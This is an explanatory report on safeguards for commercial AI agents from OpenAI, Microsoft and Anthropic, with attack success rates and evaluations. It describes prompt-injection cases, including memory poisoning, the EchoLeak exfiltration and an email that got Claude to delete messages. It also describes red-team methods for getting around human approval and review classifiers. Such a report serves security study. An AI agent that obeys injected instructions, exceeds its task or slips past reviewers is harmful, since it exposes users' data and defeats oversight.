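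Some users wanted the old abilities back. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but not get past the sign-in page. OpenAI then reversed the policy, as Notebookcheck pointed out. By November, OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described signed-in browsing, sessions that carry over between tasks, and payments with the user's confirmation. Tasks still continued after the user closed the computer.

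The agent can now work inside a signed-in account while nobody is watching, which watch mode was designed to prevent. OpenAI has added other safeguards. A second model checks for signs of phishing before the user enters a password, and the password goes to the remote browser without passing through the agent. A feature called auto-review uses OpenAI's most advanced models to check important actions involving connected tools before they happen.

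Replacing watch mode with auto-review may be an improvement. Watch mode could establish that someone was present but not that they were paying attention, which isn't a concern with a reviewing model. However, the reviewing model can make mistakes, and confirmations before payments and bookings won't stop the agent from reading private information and putting it in a web address. The contents list of the GPT-5.6 system card shows that OpenAI still tests confirmations during computer use. A comparison of how often attacks succeed with watch mode and with auto-review would be more useful, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

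Site permissions are a clear improvement over a hidden list of blocked sites, at least at the default setting. Users can also let ChatGPT approve addresses that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

Several of the limits on Atlas's agent no longer apply in the ChatGPT desktop app. ChatGPT can download files in the app's built-in browser, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and can operate other applications with permission, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI has added a rule for site tools, which let websites offer functions directly to ChatGPT. Under this rule, a website's instructions can't authorise the agent to share information or take sensitive actions.

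### Advice for companies, three years on

The same rule is central to the guide for corporate security teams that OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI tells companies to treat whatever an agent reads as untrusted, and to make sure that nothing it reads can authorise an important action. Shavit and colleagues had left attackers out of their earlier white paper.

The guide is also stricter about permission. In one example, a company's invoice-processing agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is within the payment limit, so every technical check passes. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.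 The white paper has the deployer identify actions that are too important to delegate, while the guide requires approval for even a modest payment if it falls outside the task.

OpenAI asks security teams to identify the most serious action an agent can complete without approval from a person or another system. This exposes a risk that confirmation prompts don't address. Suppose an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it is sent. The agent has already read the records by then and might disclose them by another route, so the company has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

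OpenAI's later guidance mostly refers to two parties instead of the white paper's three: the company using the agent and the provider running the platform. OpenAI states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. The provider may handle the security of the service, but the company still decides who can use the agent, what it can access and when it needs approval. The later guidance is also firmer, replacing the white paper's many open questions with a checklist for companies that includes rehearsing for incidents and reviewing an agent again whenever it gains new tools or access.

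OpenAI's most demanding recommendation is to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so that the payment system enforces the spending limit and the code repository blocks an unsafe change. OpenAI also warns, as Google's Díaz and colleagues did fifteen months earlier, against relying on models alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

OpenAI wrote this guidance for its customers and did not promise to run ChatGPT the same way. Auto-review uses one model to check another, and OpenAI's help pages don't establish whether separate software would block a payment in the cloud browser if ChatGPT failed to ask for confirmation. A company can build that block into its own payment system. Someone using ChatGPT Work at home has fewer options, though a card with a low spending limit would be a reasonable start.

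## Microsoft's Copilot agents

Most of the agents described so far start work when a person gives them a task. Microsoft also sells agents that start in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and these may run when nobody is there to approve an action or take over. The agent's builder and the customer's administrators must then do the supervision that other products leave to the user.

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for many products, and at least four of them act on someone's behalf.

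Two of the Copilot agents belong to Copilot Studio, a platform on which companies build their own agents, largely by describing in plain language what the agent should do. Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent its maker. At an event in London in October 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that makers would be able to build autonomous agents, which respond to events without human input. A public preview followed in November, according to Microsoft's monthly bulletin, *What's new in Copilot Studio*. *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025) reports that the agents became generally available in March 2025.

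Makers can also give an agent computer use, which runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and works with both websites and Windows programs. Microsoft (2025) announced the tool on 15 April 2025 and opened it to customers in the United States that September. Lazrek (2026) announced its general release on 13 May 2026 in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*.

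The other two products are both called Copilot Actions and are for individuals. The web version, which came out earlier in 2025, books rental cars, concert tickets and restaurant tables, according to Petri's *Microsoft Announces New Copilot and Agentic AI Experiences for Windows 11*. The Windows version works on files and programs on the user's PC. Microsoft announced on 17 November, in *Copilot on Windows* (2025), that this version was reaching Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows.

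### Agents that start without a user

Graebel, which relocates employees for other companies, uses a Copilot Studio agent to process relocation requests. Most requests arrive as emails with their own instructions, attachments and exceptions. According to Microsoft's *New and improved computer-using agents*, the agent interprets each email, checks the request against Graebel's business rules, enters it in Graebel's software by operating the screen, and passes on exceptions when necessary.

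Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes how an autonomous agent starts. The maker chooses an event, such as a new file, a completed task or the passing of ten minutes. When the event occurs, the agent receives a message, called the payload, with details of the event and any instructions the maker has added. The agent can then choose only from the actions the maker has given it. It reacts to real events only after the maker publishes it, and from then on it reacts every time the event occurs.

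A confirmation prompt is of little use in an agent that runs unattended. If the agent asks for a password when nobody is there to answer, the run can't continue. Microsoft therefore tells makers of autonomous agents to give every action working credentials that require no user input. Operator's users could look at a basket and decide whether to pay, but the maker of an autonomous agent has to make that kind of decision in advance for every email the agent might receive.

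The absence of a user also makes an attack easier to start. To hijack Operator, an attacker had to wait for somebody to send the agent to a malicious page. If an agent starts when an email arrives, anyone who knows the address may be able to start it, and the same email can carry the attack. The trigger's payload can also put a stranger's words in the same message as the maker's instructions. In Microsoft's example of a trigger for database changes, the default payload includes an instruction to use the content of the changed row. Makers can restrict which events set off a trigger, but an agent that handles customer requests has to accept emails from outside the organization.

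Event triggers can sign in only with the credentials of the agent's maker, and if the agent is to run by itself, every action that needs a sign-in must use them too. If a personnel manager builds an agent that greets new employees and publishes it to the whole department, a colleague who chats with it may be able to reach files that otherwise only the manager could open. Microsoft warns makers about this just before they publish.

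Microsoft's own guidance lists this kind of problem. In April 2025, a month after autonomous agents became generally available, the company published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), which its AI Red Team compiled from its own tests and from interviews with people inside and outside the company. The taxonomy lists event-driven agents as a common type. Under "incorrect permissions", it describes a case in which an agent turns confidential personnel data into task lists and someone persuades it to reveal the data as well.

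Microsoft's guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can limit what the agent may do and trace what it did. An agent that uses its maker's credentials has the maker's permissions, which are probably broader than its job requires. Restricting agents to those credentials diverges from the guidance, though the product came out before the guidance and Microsoft describes the restriction as current rather than permanent.

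### Who switches the controls on

Microsoft has documented plenty of controls for these products. Many of them do nothing until somebody sets them up.

| Control | Product | Starting position | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event triggers | Copilot Studio | Available if company policy permits | Administrator can block them |
| Record of each run | Copilot Studio | Available to the maker | Not documented |
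| Limits on data and connectors | Copilot Studio | Depend on company policy | Administrator |
| List of permitted sites and programs | Computer use | Any site or program | Maker |
| Human reviewer | Computer use | None until somebody assigns one | Maker |
| Credentials for the machine | Computer use | The maker's | Maker can require the user's |
| Browser hosted by Microsoft | Computer use | Allowed | Administrator can turn it off |
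| Agent features | Windows | Off | User of the PC |

The maker is in the most awkward position. Microsoft says that makers set an agent's guardrails by writing its instructions and choosing its knowledge sources and actions. The choice of actions is a firm limit, because an agent without a tool for deleting files can't call one. Instructions are much weaker, because a prompt injection is an attempt to override them. The maker may be a sales manager who has never had to think about this difference, and Microsoft advertises the product partly as a way to build agents without code.

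The maker can view a record of each run, much like the white paper's ledger, that shows the steps the agent took and its reasons for them. The first version was narrower than the announcement suggested. Microsoft noted in its release plan that this version would record only interactions with the maker.

Administrators have stronger controls. They can block agents from using certain connectors and actions, block event triggers altogether, and receive alerts about agent activity through Microsoft's security products. According to Microsoft's announcement of security features, they can also require the end user to sign in before an agent uses a connector. That prevents the personnel manager's colleague from using the manager's access, but an agent started by an event has no end user to sign in. A company therefore has to choose between this protection and letting the agent run by itself.

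When no user is present, a better way to get a person's approval is to build it into the process around the agent. Copilot Studio's agent flows, generally available since 31 March 2025, carry out a fixed sequence of steps. Since May 2026, Microsoft has been previewing a way to put a computer-using agent inside a workflow that also contains approvals and business rules. Every purchase could then require a manager's approval, whether or not the model recognised it as important. Bryan and colleagues had recommended this kind of fixed control over what an agent does next, but warned that too much of it removes the benefit of using an agent.

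Some companies avoid the problem by giving agents tasks where people review the output. Pets at Home, a British pet care business, built an agent that assembles cases for its profit protection team. Skilled staff then review the cases, so a bad summary wastes their time but doesn't by itself lead to an accusation.

### Computer use with nobody at the screen

An agent that uses a computer through its mouse and keyboard needs more supervision than one with a short list of actions, because it can do almost anything on that computer. In April 2026, a month before the general release of its computer use tool, Microsoft stated in its documentation that the tool could operate any website or program unless the agent's maker restricted it.

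The restriction had also become looser. When the public preview opened in September 2025, Microsoft said a run would stop automatically if the agent tried to go outside the maker's list. According to the April documentation, the agent could still open other sites but could not click or type on them. That prevents it from filling in a form on an unapproved site, but not from reading an injected instruction there or leaking data through the web address it opens.

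For more protection, Microsoft advises customers to use a dedicated machine, give the agent's account few permissions, allow only trusted websites and install only the programs it needs. This resembles the advice Anthropic gave developers in 2024, and customers again have to do most of the work. But with Microsoft's hosted browser, they don't have to supply a machine for web tasks. An administrator notice reproduced by itelio (2025) shows that Microsoft enabled the browser by default in September 2025.

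Reliability was poor for a tool meant to run unattended. In June 2026, after the general release, Microsoft put the success rate at about 80 per cent for web tasks and 35 per cent for desktop programs. Microsoft doesn't say how many failures are harmless, such as getting stuck on a date picker, and how many leave a wrong entry in somebody's accounts. It does say that the tool is not intended for financial transactions, a sensible restriction that relies on customers reading it.

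One of Microsoft's sample instructions, however, has the agent copy invoice details from a PDF into a form and submit it, with “no confirmation needed”. Microsoft also advises makers to tell the agent explicitly when it need not ask for permission to submit a form. OpenAI had trained its computer use model to ask before steps like this, so the maker's instruction may remove one of the few safeguards that came with the model. Makers have a practical reason to include it, since an unattended agent that stops to ask will never finish. Still, submitting an invoice can lead to a payment, and a new maker is likely to copy the example.

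Microsoft has the maker of a Copilot agent name a reviewer in advance to stand in for the absent user. If the agent detects instructions that look harmful, it emails the reviewer and waits. If nobody answers within a set time, the run stops, which is much safer than treating silence as approval.

The reviewer may not know what they are approving. Each run belongs to the person who started it, and Microsoft warns that any other reviewer probably can't see the activity and so can't properly check the request. Bryan and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks a user to approve an email without showing the recipients or contents. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to the wrong people.

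In January 2026 the feature covered potentially irreversible or forbidden actions but not general requests for confirmation, according to an earlier version of Microsoft's FAQ. By June the agent could also ask the reviewer about missing or ambiguous information. Microsoft added that the model might not ask when a person would want it to, and told customers not to rely on the feature as a fail-safe.

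Microsoft has done better at recording what its agents do. *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* describes replays with screenshots, logs of each click and reports that a company can export for an audit. Customers can keep these records for seven days or longer, even indefinitely, or choose to store very little. The same update introduced stored passwords, which the model never sees, so that agents could sign in by themselves at night. Microsoft told customers they no longer had to "babysit" unattended runs, but given the success rates it published, someone should at least review the logs each morning.

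### A poisoned memory

An agent with memory can do harm long after an attack. Bryan and colleagues tested this on an email assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could reply to an email, ignore it or notify its owner, and it decided what to store in its memory.

The researchers first sent one malicious email that presented an instruction as a new office procedure. They wanted the assistant to remember the instruction and forward confidential correspondence about the company's software to an outside address. They then sent 30 harmless test emails, ten for each of the three possible responses. The ten that needed a reply all concerned the company's code.

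The assistant followed the planted instruction for four of those ten emails. It replied to the other six without checking its memory. When the researchers changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

Ten emails are too few for a precise estimate, and an assistant with a true rate of 20 or 70 per cent could plausibly have produced four successes. But the researchers could see why the attack had failed in the other cases, which makes their explanation for the increase convincing. The result is uncomfortable for makers because telling an assistant to consult its memory is an obvious way to make it more useful, and here it roughly doubled the attack success rate.

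The attack would be hard to notice in an agent that nobody watches. The assistant still handled unrelated emails normally, so a routine test might find nothing wrong. If the malicious email had arrived weeks earlier, a maker who checked the activity log for the harmful run might see only that an innocent question about software had triggered it.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends requiring outside authentication or validation for every change to an agent's memory. This would prevent the assistant from accepting a new procedure just because it appeared in an email. Someone would have to approve each change, unless the system could check the source automatically. Microsoft also recommends limiting which parts of a system can use the memory and controlling the form of what they store.

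A year later, Microsoft was dealing with memory flaws that outside researchers had reported. Its *Guarding AI memory* (2026) credits three of these researchers, including Johann Rehberger, who had also hijacked Claude's computer use. The post's first design principle, which is close to the 2025 advice, is to establish who intended a memory and where it came from before storing it.

### A leak without an action to approve

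Bryan and colleagues wrote that prompt injection may be the most significant way agents fail. They advised developers to limit their trust in outside data and use techniques that help models distinguish data from instructions. Two months later, a flaw in a major Microsoft product showed the importance of these precautions.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and files. The company Aim Security discovered that an outsider could exploit it by sending an email. Copilot followed instructions in the message, retrieved other data from the organisation and put it into a request that the attacker could observe, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The attacker needed no account at the organisation, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

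Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The title of *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls it the first real-world “zero-click” attack of this kind on a language model product in use. The researchers had demonstrated it under controlled conditions, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft runs the service, so it could fix the flaw there.

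A confirmation prompt would probably not have helped, because Copilot didn't buy or delete anything, and it leaked the data in a request that an ordinary user would have had no reason to think about. The customer's administrators could have reduced the possible loss by limiting what Copilot could read, but only Microsoft could close the route by which the data left. This supports OpenAI's later advice to limit an agent's access to data as well as its actions. That advice matters even more for triggered agents in Copilot Studio, which can process an outsider's email while using the maker's access.

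### Agents in Windows

Microsoft was more cautious with Copilot Actions in Windows, which began reaching Windows Insiders almost seven months after the taxonomy came out. The feature is off by default, as Pureinfotech's *Microsoft brings agentic AI to Windows 11 with Copilot Actions* notes, so a Windows update alone doesn't let an agent use someone's files.

Once the user turns on the agent, it works in its own desktop, called the agent workspace. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent has a Windows account separate from the user's. Windows can therefore give the agent and the user different permissions and tell their actions apart. The workspace limits what the agent can see of the user's desktop, and the user can authorise its actions, monitor it and take over. This design follows the taxonomy's advice on identity and isolation much more closely than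 an autonomous agent that uses its maker's credentials.

The separation is only partial, because an agent that organises files needs access to them. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported that agents could reach commonly used folders, including Desktop, Pictures and Videos. Many people keep private documents on their desktop, so a hijacked agent could steal them without access to any other folder.

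The agent can also work in the background while the user does something else, which makes the ability to take over less useful. Google made the same compromise when it let Mariner run several tasks at once. Microsoft labelled the Windows feature experimental, warned that it might struggle with complicated interfaces and asked testers to monitor it closely, according to Windows Report's *Copilot Actions Starts Rolling Out to Windows Insiders*. That is reasonable for volunteers testing unfinished software, but it would be a poor basis for a general release because the main reason to have a separate desktop is that nobody has to watch it.

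Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a gradual rollout to Windows Insiders. On 5 December 2025, Microsoft updated the page to cover agent connectors that run in the workspace.

### A prototype built around the user

Microsoft's researchers had meanwhile been trying an alternative to autonomous agents, in which a person stays involved throughout a task. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an open-source research prototype of this design. The researchers argue that agents still do worse than people at most kinds of work, including using computers, and that a little human help can make an imperfect agent productive.

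In co-planning, the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent starts. In co-tasking, they share the work. Action guards require the user's approval before risky steps, and a long-term memory lets the agent use earlier work. Users can also run several tasks at once, so even this prototype isn't designed to need their full attention.

The researchers tested it on standard agent tasks, with simulated users and with real people, and ran separate safety tests. They concluded that the design could make working with agents safer and more efficient. This modest claim about a prototype doesn't establish that any one feature would reduce errors in a commercial product.

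Some features of Microsoft's products are similar to the prototype's. Copilot Actions in Windows lets the user monitor the agent and take over, much as co-tasking does. The named reviewer in Copilot Studio resembles an action guard, except that the reviewer may know nothing about the task. Co-planning has no close equivalent in a triggered agent. The maker writes instructions and tests them on past events, but the agent plans its response to each new email with nobody to correct it. These similarities don't show that the product teams took their ideas from the prototype, since other companies already offered takeover and confirmation.

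### What a year of attacks found

In June 2026 Microsoft revised the taxonomy after twelve months of testing agents already in use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that getting around human approval was the weakness Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently. The post gives no success rates and doesn't name the products, so it doesn't show how badly any particular Copilot agent did.

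The testers sent so many requests that people got tired of reading them. They split a harmful task into small steps, none of which seemed to need a review. They also manipulated systems in which a model decides when to involve a person, so that the model didn't. In several tests, an outside message led to stolen data or access to further systems, with no human involvement after somebody started the agent.

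Some of the testers' most damaging attacks began with asking an agent how it worked. Agents sometimes revealed which tools they had or what would cause them to request approval, and an attacker who knows this can plan around it. Computer use gave attackers another opening, because a screen can contain text that influences the model but is too small for a person to read.

Microsoft now recommends a stricter approval process, in which the system splits a combined action into its parts before asking for approval. It should describe each part from the actual command, because a hijacked agent may describe its actions misleadingly. Microsoft also recommends stronger approval for actions that are harder to reverse, and advises companies to watch for unusual numbers of requests, which may mean that someone is trying to wear the reviewer down.

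Microsoft's most relevant recommendation for Copilot Studio is that fixed rules, not a model's judgement, should determine when the system asks for confirmation. In the same month that it gave this advice, Microsoft described the reviewer feature for computer use as depending on “probabilistic model behavior”, although its own testers had already found ways around such designs. Microsoft was open about the limitation, and makers can work around it by adding a fixed approval step to a workflow. But they have to know that the built-in reviewer isn't enough, and in its invoice example Microsoft teaches them to leave confirmation out.

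## Claude for Chrome, from pilot to general release

Microsoft's testers wanted fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to determine when an agent asks for approval. Anthropic instead gave a model more of that decision as its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, moved from pilot to general release. In the small pilot that began in August 2025, users confirmed risky actions. By the general release in 2026, under the name Claude in Chrome, a second model approved most actions by default, and users could change a setting to be asked each time.

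### The August 2025 framework

Anthropic published its framework for trustworthy agents in the same month as the pilot. The first of the framework's five principles is that people should keep control over how an agent pursues its goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. For example, if an agent that manages expenses finds a company overspending on software, a person should probably approve before the agent cancels any subscriptions.

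Transparency means that users can follow the agent's reasoning. If someone asks an agent to reduce customer churn and it contacts the facilities team about office layouts, they may be baffled unless it explains that customers leave more often when their sales rep sits in a noisy area. Aligning agents with what users want is harder. An agent told to "organize my files" might go far beyond the request by deleting apparent duplicates and rearranging every folder. The framework also covers privacy (an agent shouldn't carry one department's confidential plans into its work for another) and security, including protection against prompt injection.

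Anthropic used Claude Code, its agent for programmers, as its example. By default, Claude Code could read files in the folder where the user had started it, but had to ask before changing code or systems. Users could permanently approve routine tasks and could stop the agent at any time.

This rule suits programming better than browsing. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files, so ordinary software can detect which one the agent is about to use. In a browser, software often can't predict what a click will do, and even reading a page exposes the agent to prompt injection.

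### A pilot for 1,000 subscribers

Anthropic opened Claude for Chrome on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. The extension put Claude in a panel beside the web page and let it click buttons and fill in forms. The release was much smaller than the 2024 computer use beta, which had been open to any developer. Anthropic also built this product itself, so it was both model developer and deployer.

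SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) describes the main controls. Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to each website, and Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content. An optional autonomous mode let Claude work with less supervision, although BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reported that this mode kept some protections for sensitive actions.

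Anthropic tested the autonomous mode with 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. Without mitigations, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 11.2 per cent with them. In one successful attack on the unprotected version, Claude deleted the user's other messages without asking after reading an email about "mailbox hygiene" with instructions to do so and a claim that no further confirmation was necessary.

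*Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* describes a separate set of four browser-specific attack types. The mitigations did better on these, reducing the attack success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero. They covered, for example, hidden form fields and malicious text in web addresses (PPC Land, 2025).

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2 per cent “a catastrophic failure rate” and doubted that anyone should release this kind of agent without completely reliable protection. Willison credited Anthropic with being open about the risks and noted that the company did not recommend the autonomous mode. But the default mode depended on users making good security decisions, which Willison thought was unreasonable to expect.

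The 11.2 per cent figure applies only when Claude encounters an attack, and most web pages don't contain one. Still, the mailbox example supports Willison's point about users. Site permissions do little against that attack, because the malicious text arrives in the user's own inbox, a site most people would trust.

Anthropic thought browser agents were inevitable, but said it kept the pilot small because it still had vulnerabilities to fix and wanted attack success rates much closer to zero before a wider release. Internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of real browsing, so it planned to use what it learned from the pilot to improve its classifiers and permission controls.

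### From pilot to general release

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the pilot reached 10,000 users on 16 September. The same day, Claude became able to keep working after the user switched tabs. All Max subscribers got access on 24 November, and subscribers to every other paid plan got it on 18 December. The November update added scheduled tasks. It also let users approve a plan once, after which Claude could carry it out without asking again, so Anthropic was already reducing interruptions before it introduced automatic approval.

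With the November expansion, Anthropic published results against a stronger, adaptive attacker. This attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, counting only those the model encountered.

| Model | No added safeguards | Pilot's original safeguards | November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
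| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards did little to stop this attacker, so the pilot's users had been relying mostly on the model's own resistance and on their own attention. The new safeguards were much better. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 per cent attack success rate was a meaningful risk, but was comfortable enough to move the extension from research preview to beta.

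General release followed in 2026, most likely in summer or autumn. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives no day or month, but it dates the pilot to the previous year and reports tests of Opus 5, a model in use by early August 2026. Anthropic made the extension available on every paid plan, with automatic approval switched on.

### How automatic approval works

The mechanism comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic introduced it as "auto mode" in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the earlier ask-first defaults "purposefully conservative" and says they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93 per cent of requests, and some turned the prompts off.

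Suppose a user asks Claude in Chrome to draft replies to some emails, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest of the inbox to an attacker.

1. Claude opens the message. A detector called a probe scans the text for signs of an injection. If it finds any, it warns Claude to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user.
2. If the probe misses the attack, or Claude ignores the warning, Claude may try to forward the emails. Before it can, a classifier compares the action with what the user originally asked for. The user wanted drafts, so the classifier should block the forwarding.
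3. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task, or asks the user what to do.
4. If Claude keeps running into blocks, the extension returns to asking for permission at each step. In Claude Code, this happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

In Claude Code, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages to keep injected instructions from reaching the classifier. Google's critic in Chrome uses much the same separation.

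Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It was worse at spotting unauthorised actions when it was also given Claude's messages and the material Claude had read. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with instructions to block uncertain cases. It examines only flagged actions more carefully, which limits the processing needed for monitoring. Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code subscribers on several plans for this extra processing. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that automatic approval in the browser uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes.

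The design probably fits Claude Code better than a browser, where clicks are harder to interpret than written commands. If the browser's classifier can't see the page, it needs another way to tell a "Send" button from a "Save draft" button. Anthropic says it uses the same mechanism in both products but doesn't explain in the announcement how the browser version makes this distinction.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in Claude Code than in a browser. Programmers can review and reverse the agent's edits to project files with version control, software that keeps earlier copies, but they can't use it to recall a message sent to a stranger. Claude Code therefore lets the agent edit files inside a project without a classifier check.

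### What the classifier misses

Anthropic published three results for the Claude Code classifier in March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work and missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It also missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent.

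The quick first check alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of those 52 cases, but would also have blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer needless blocks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier takes this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The framework's example of an agent organising files raises the same difficulty, because a classifier has to infer what "organize" includes, which the user could simply state. Anthropic conceded that automatic approval is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

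Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later helped Anthropic improve the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. When Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Of the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

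Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts (72 scenarios, ten times each) succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 with automatic approval on. But even without added safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no attacks to stop that the models didn't already resist.

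The OpenAI results from the same evaluation are more informative about what a reviewing model can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to automatic approval. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both companies' models, so it did not test the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension.

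### New attacks on the browser agent

By the extension's general release, no attack in the original test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and classifiers, according to the release announcement. Anthropic retired that test and replaced it with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Model | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
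| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Probes, the strongest safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The rates count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes never opens the page containing the attack. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and judged them all low in severity.

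Opus 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.5 even without added safeguards, so much of the improvement came from better training. The added safeguards stopped nearly all the remaining attacks in this test. A 0.3 per cent success rate is still too high by Willison's standard of complete reliability, since an attacker who reached a thousand users could expect about three successes. But it is low enough that the 2025 description "catastrophic" is hard to apply to the current product.

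The zeros may not hold if attacks change again, because safeguards that had looked very effective on Opus 4.5 did almost nothing against the stronger attacks. In November 2025, the new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on that model from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. Against the stronger attacks, the best safeguards from that month cut the rate only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent.

Opus 5 did less well in a test that wasn't specific to browsers, which shows that the model itself can still be fooled. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in this test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

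### What still needs the user

Anthropic's help pages list actions that always need the user's permission, even when automatic approval is on, and others that Claude may not take in any mode.

| Action | Pilot, August 2025 | Help pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Confirmation | Prohibited |
| Entering sensitive personal information | Confirmation | Permission; card and ID data prohibited |
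| Publishing | Confirmation | Not on the list of actions that always need permission |
| Granting another service access | Not documented | Permission |
| Creating an account | Not documented | Prohibited |
| Permanently deleting emails or files | Not documented | Prohibited |
| Using a financial site | Blocked | Permission |
| Using an adult or known pirate site | Blocked | Blocked |

The ban on permanent deletion would stop an attack like the mailbox one from the pilot if it is reliably enforced, but the permissions guide doesn't explain how enforcement works. The guide's list of prohibited actions also includes following instructions found in emails or web pages. No software rule can guarantee that, so at least this item must describe how Claude should behave.

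Anthropic's documents are also inconsistent about purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them, while *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a post from shortly before the general release, says that Claude asks first. Both rules are stricter than leaving purchases to the classifier, but users should be able to find out which rule applies.

The pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude now asks before opening one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The page strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. It also says users are responsible for everything Claude does in their browser, including messages it sends and purchases it makes.

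### Has Anthropic kept to its framework?

Claude Code, the framework's example of human control, no longer works as Anthropic described it. On 14 August 2026, a year after the framework, automatic approval became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. In organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, Claude Code still starts in manual mode unless someone selects another mode.

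This does not by itself break a commitment, because Anthropic said it aimed to follow the principles, and the relevant principle concerns control over high-stakes decisions in particular. The ask-first rule was one way to provide that control. In the framework, Anthropic also said that the right balance between autonomy and oversight would vary and that it expected to revise its advice.

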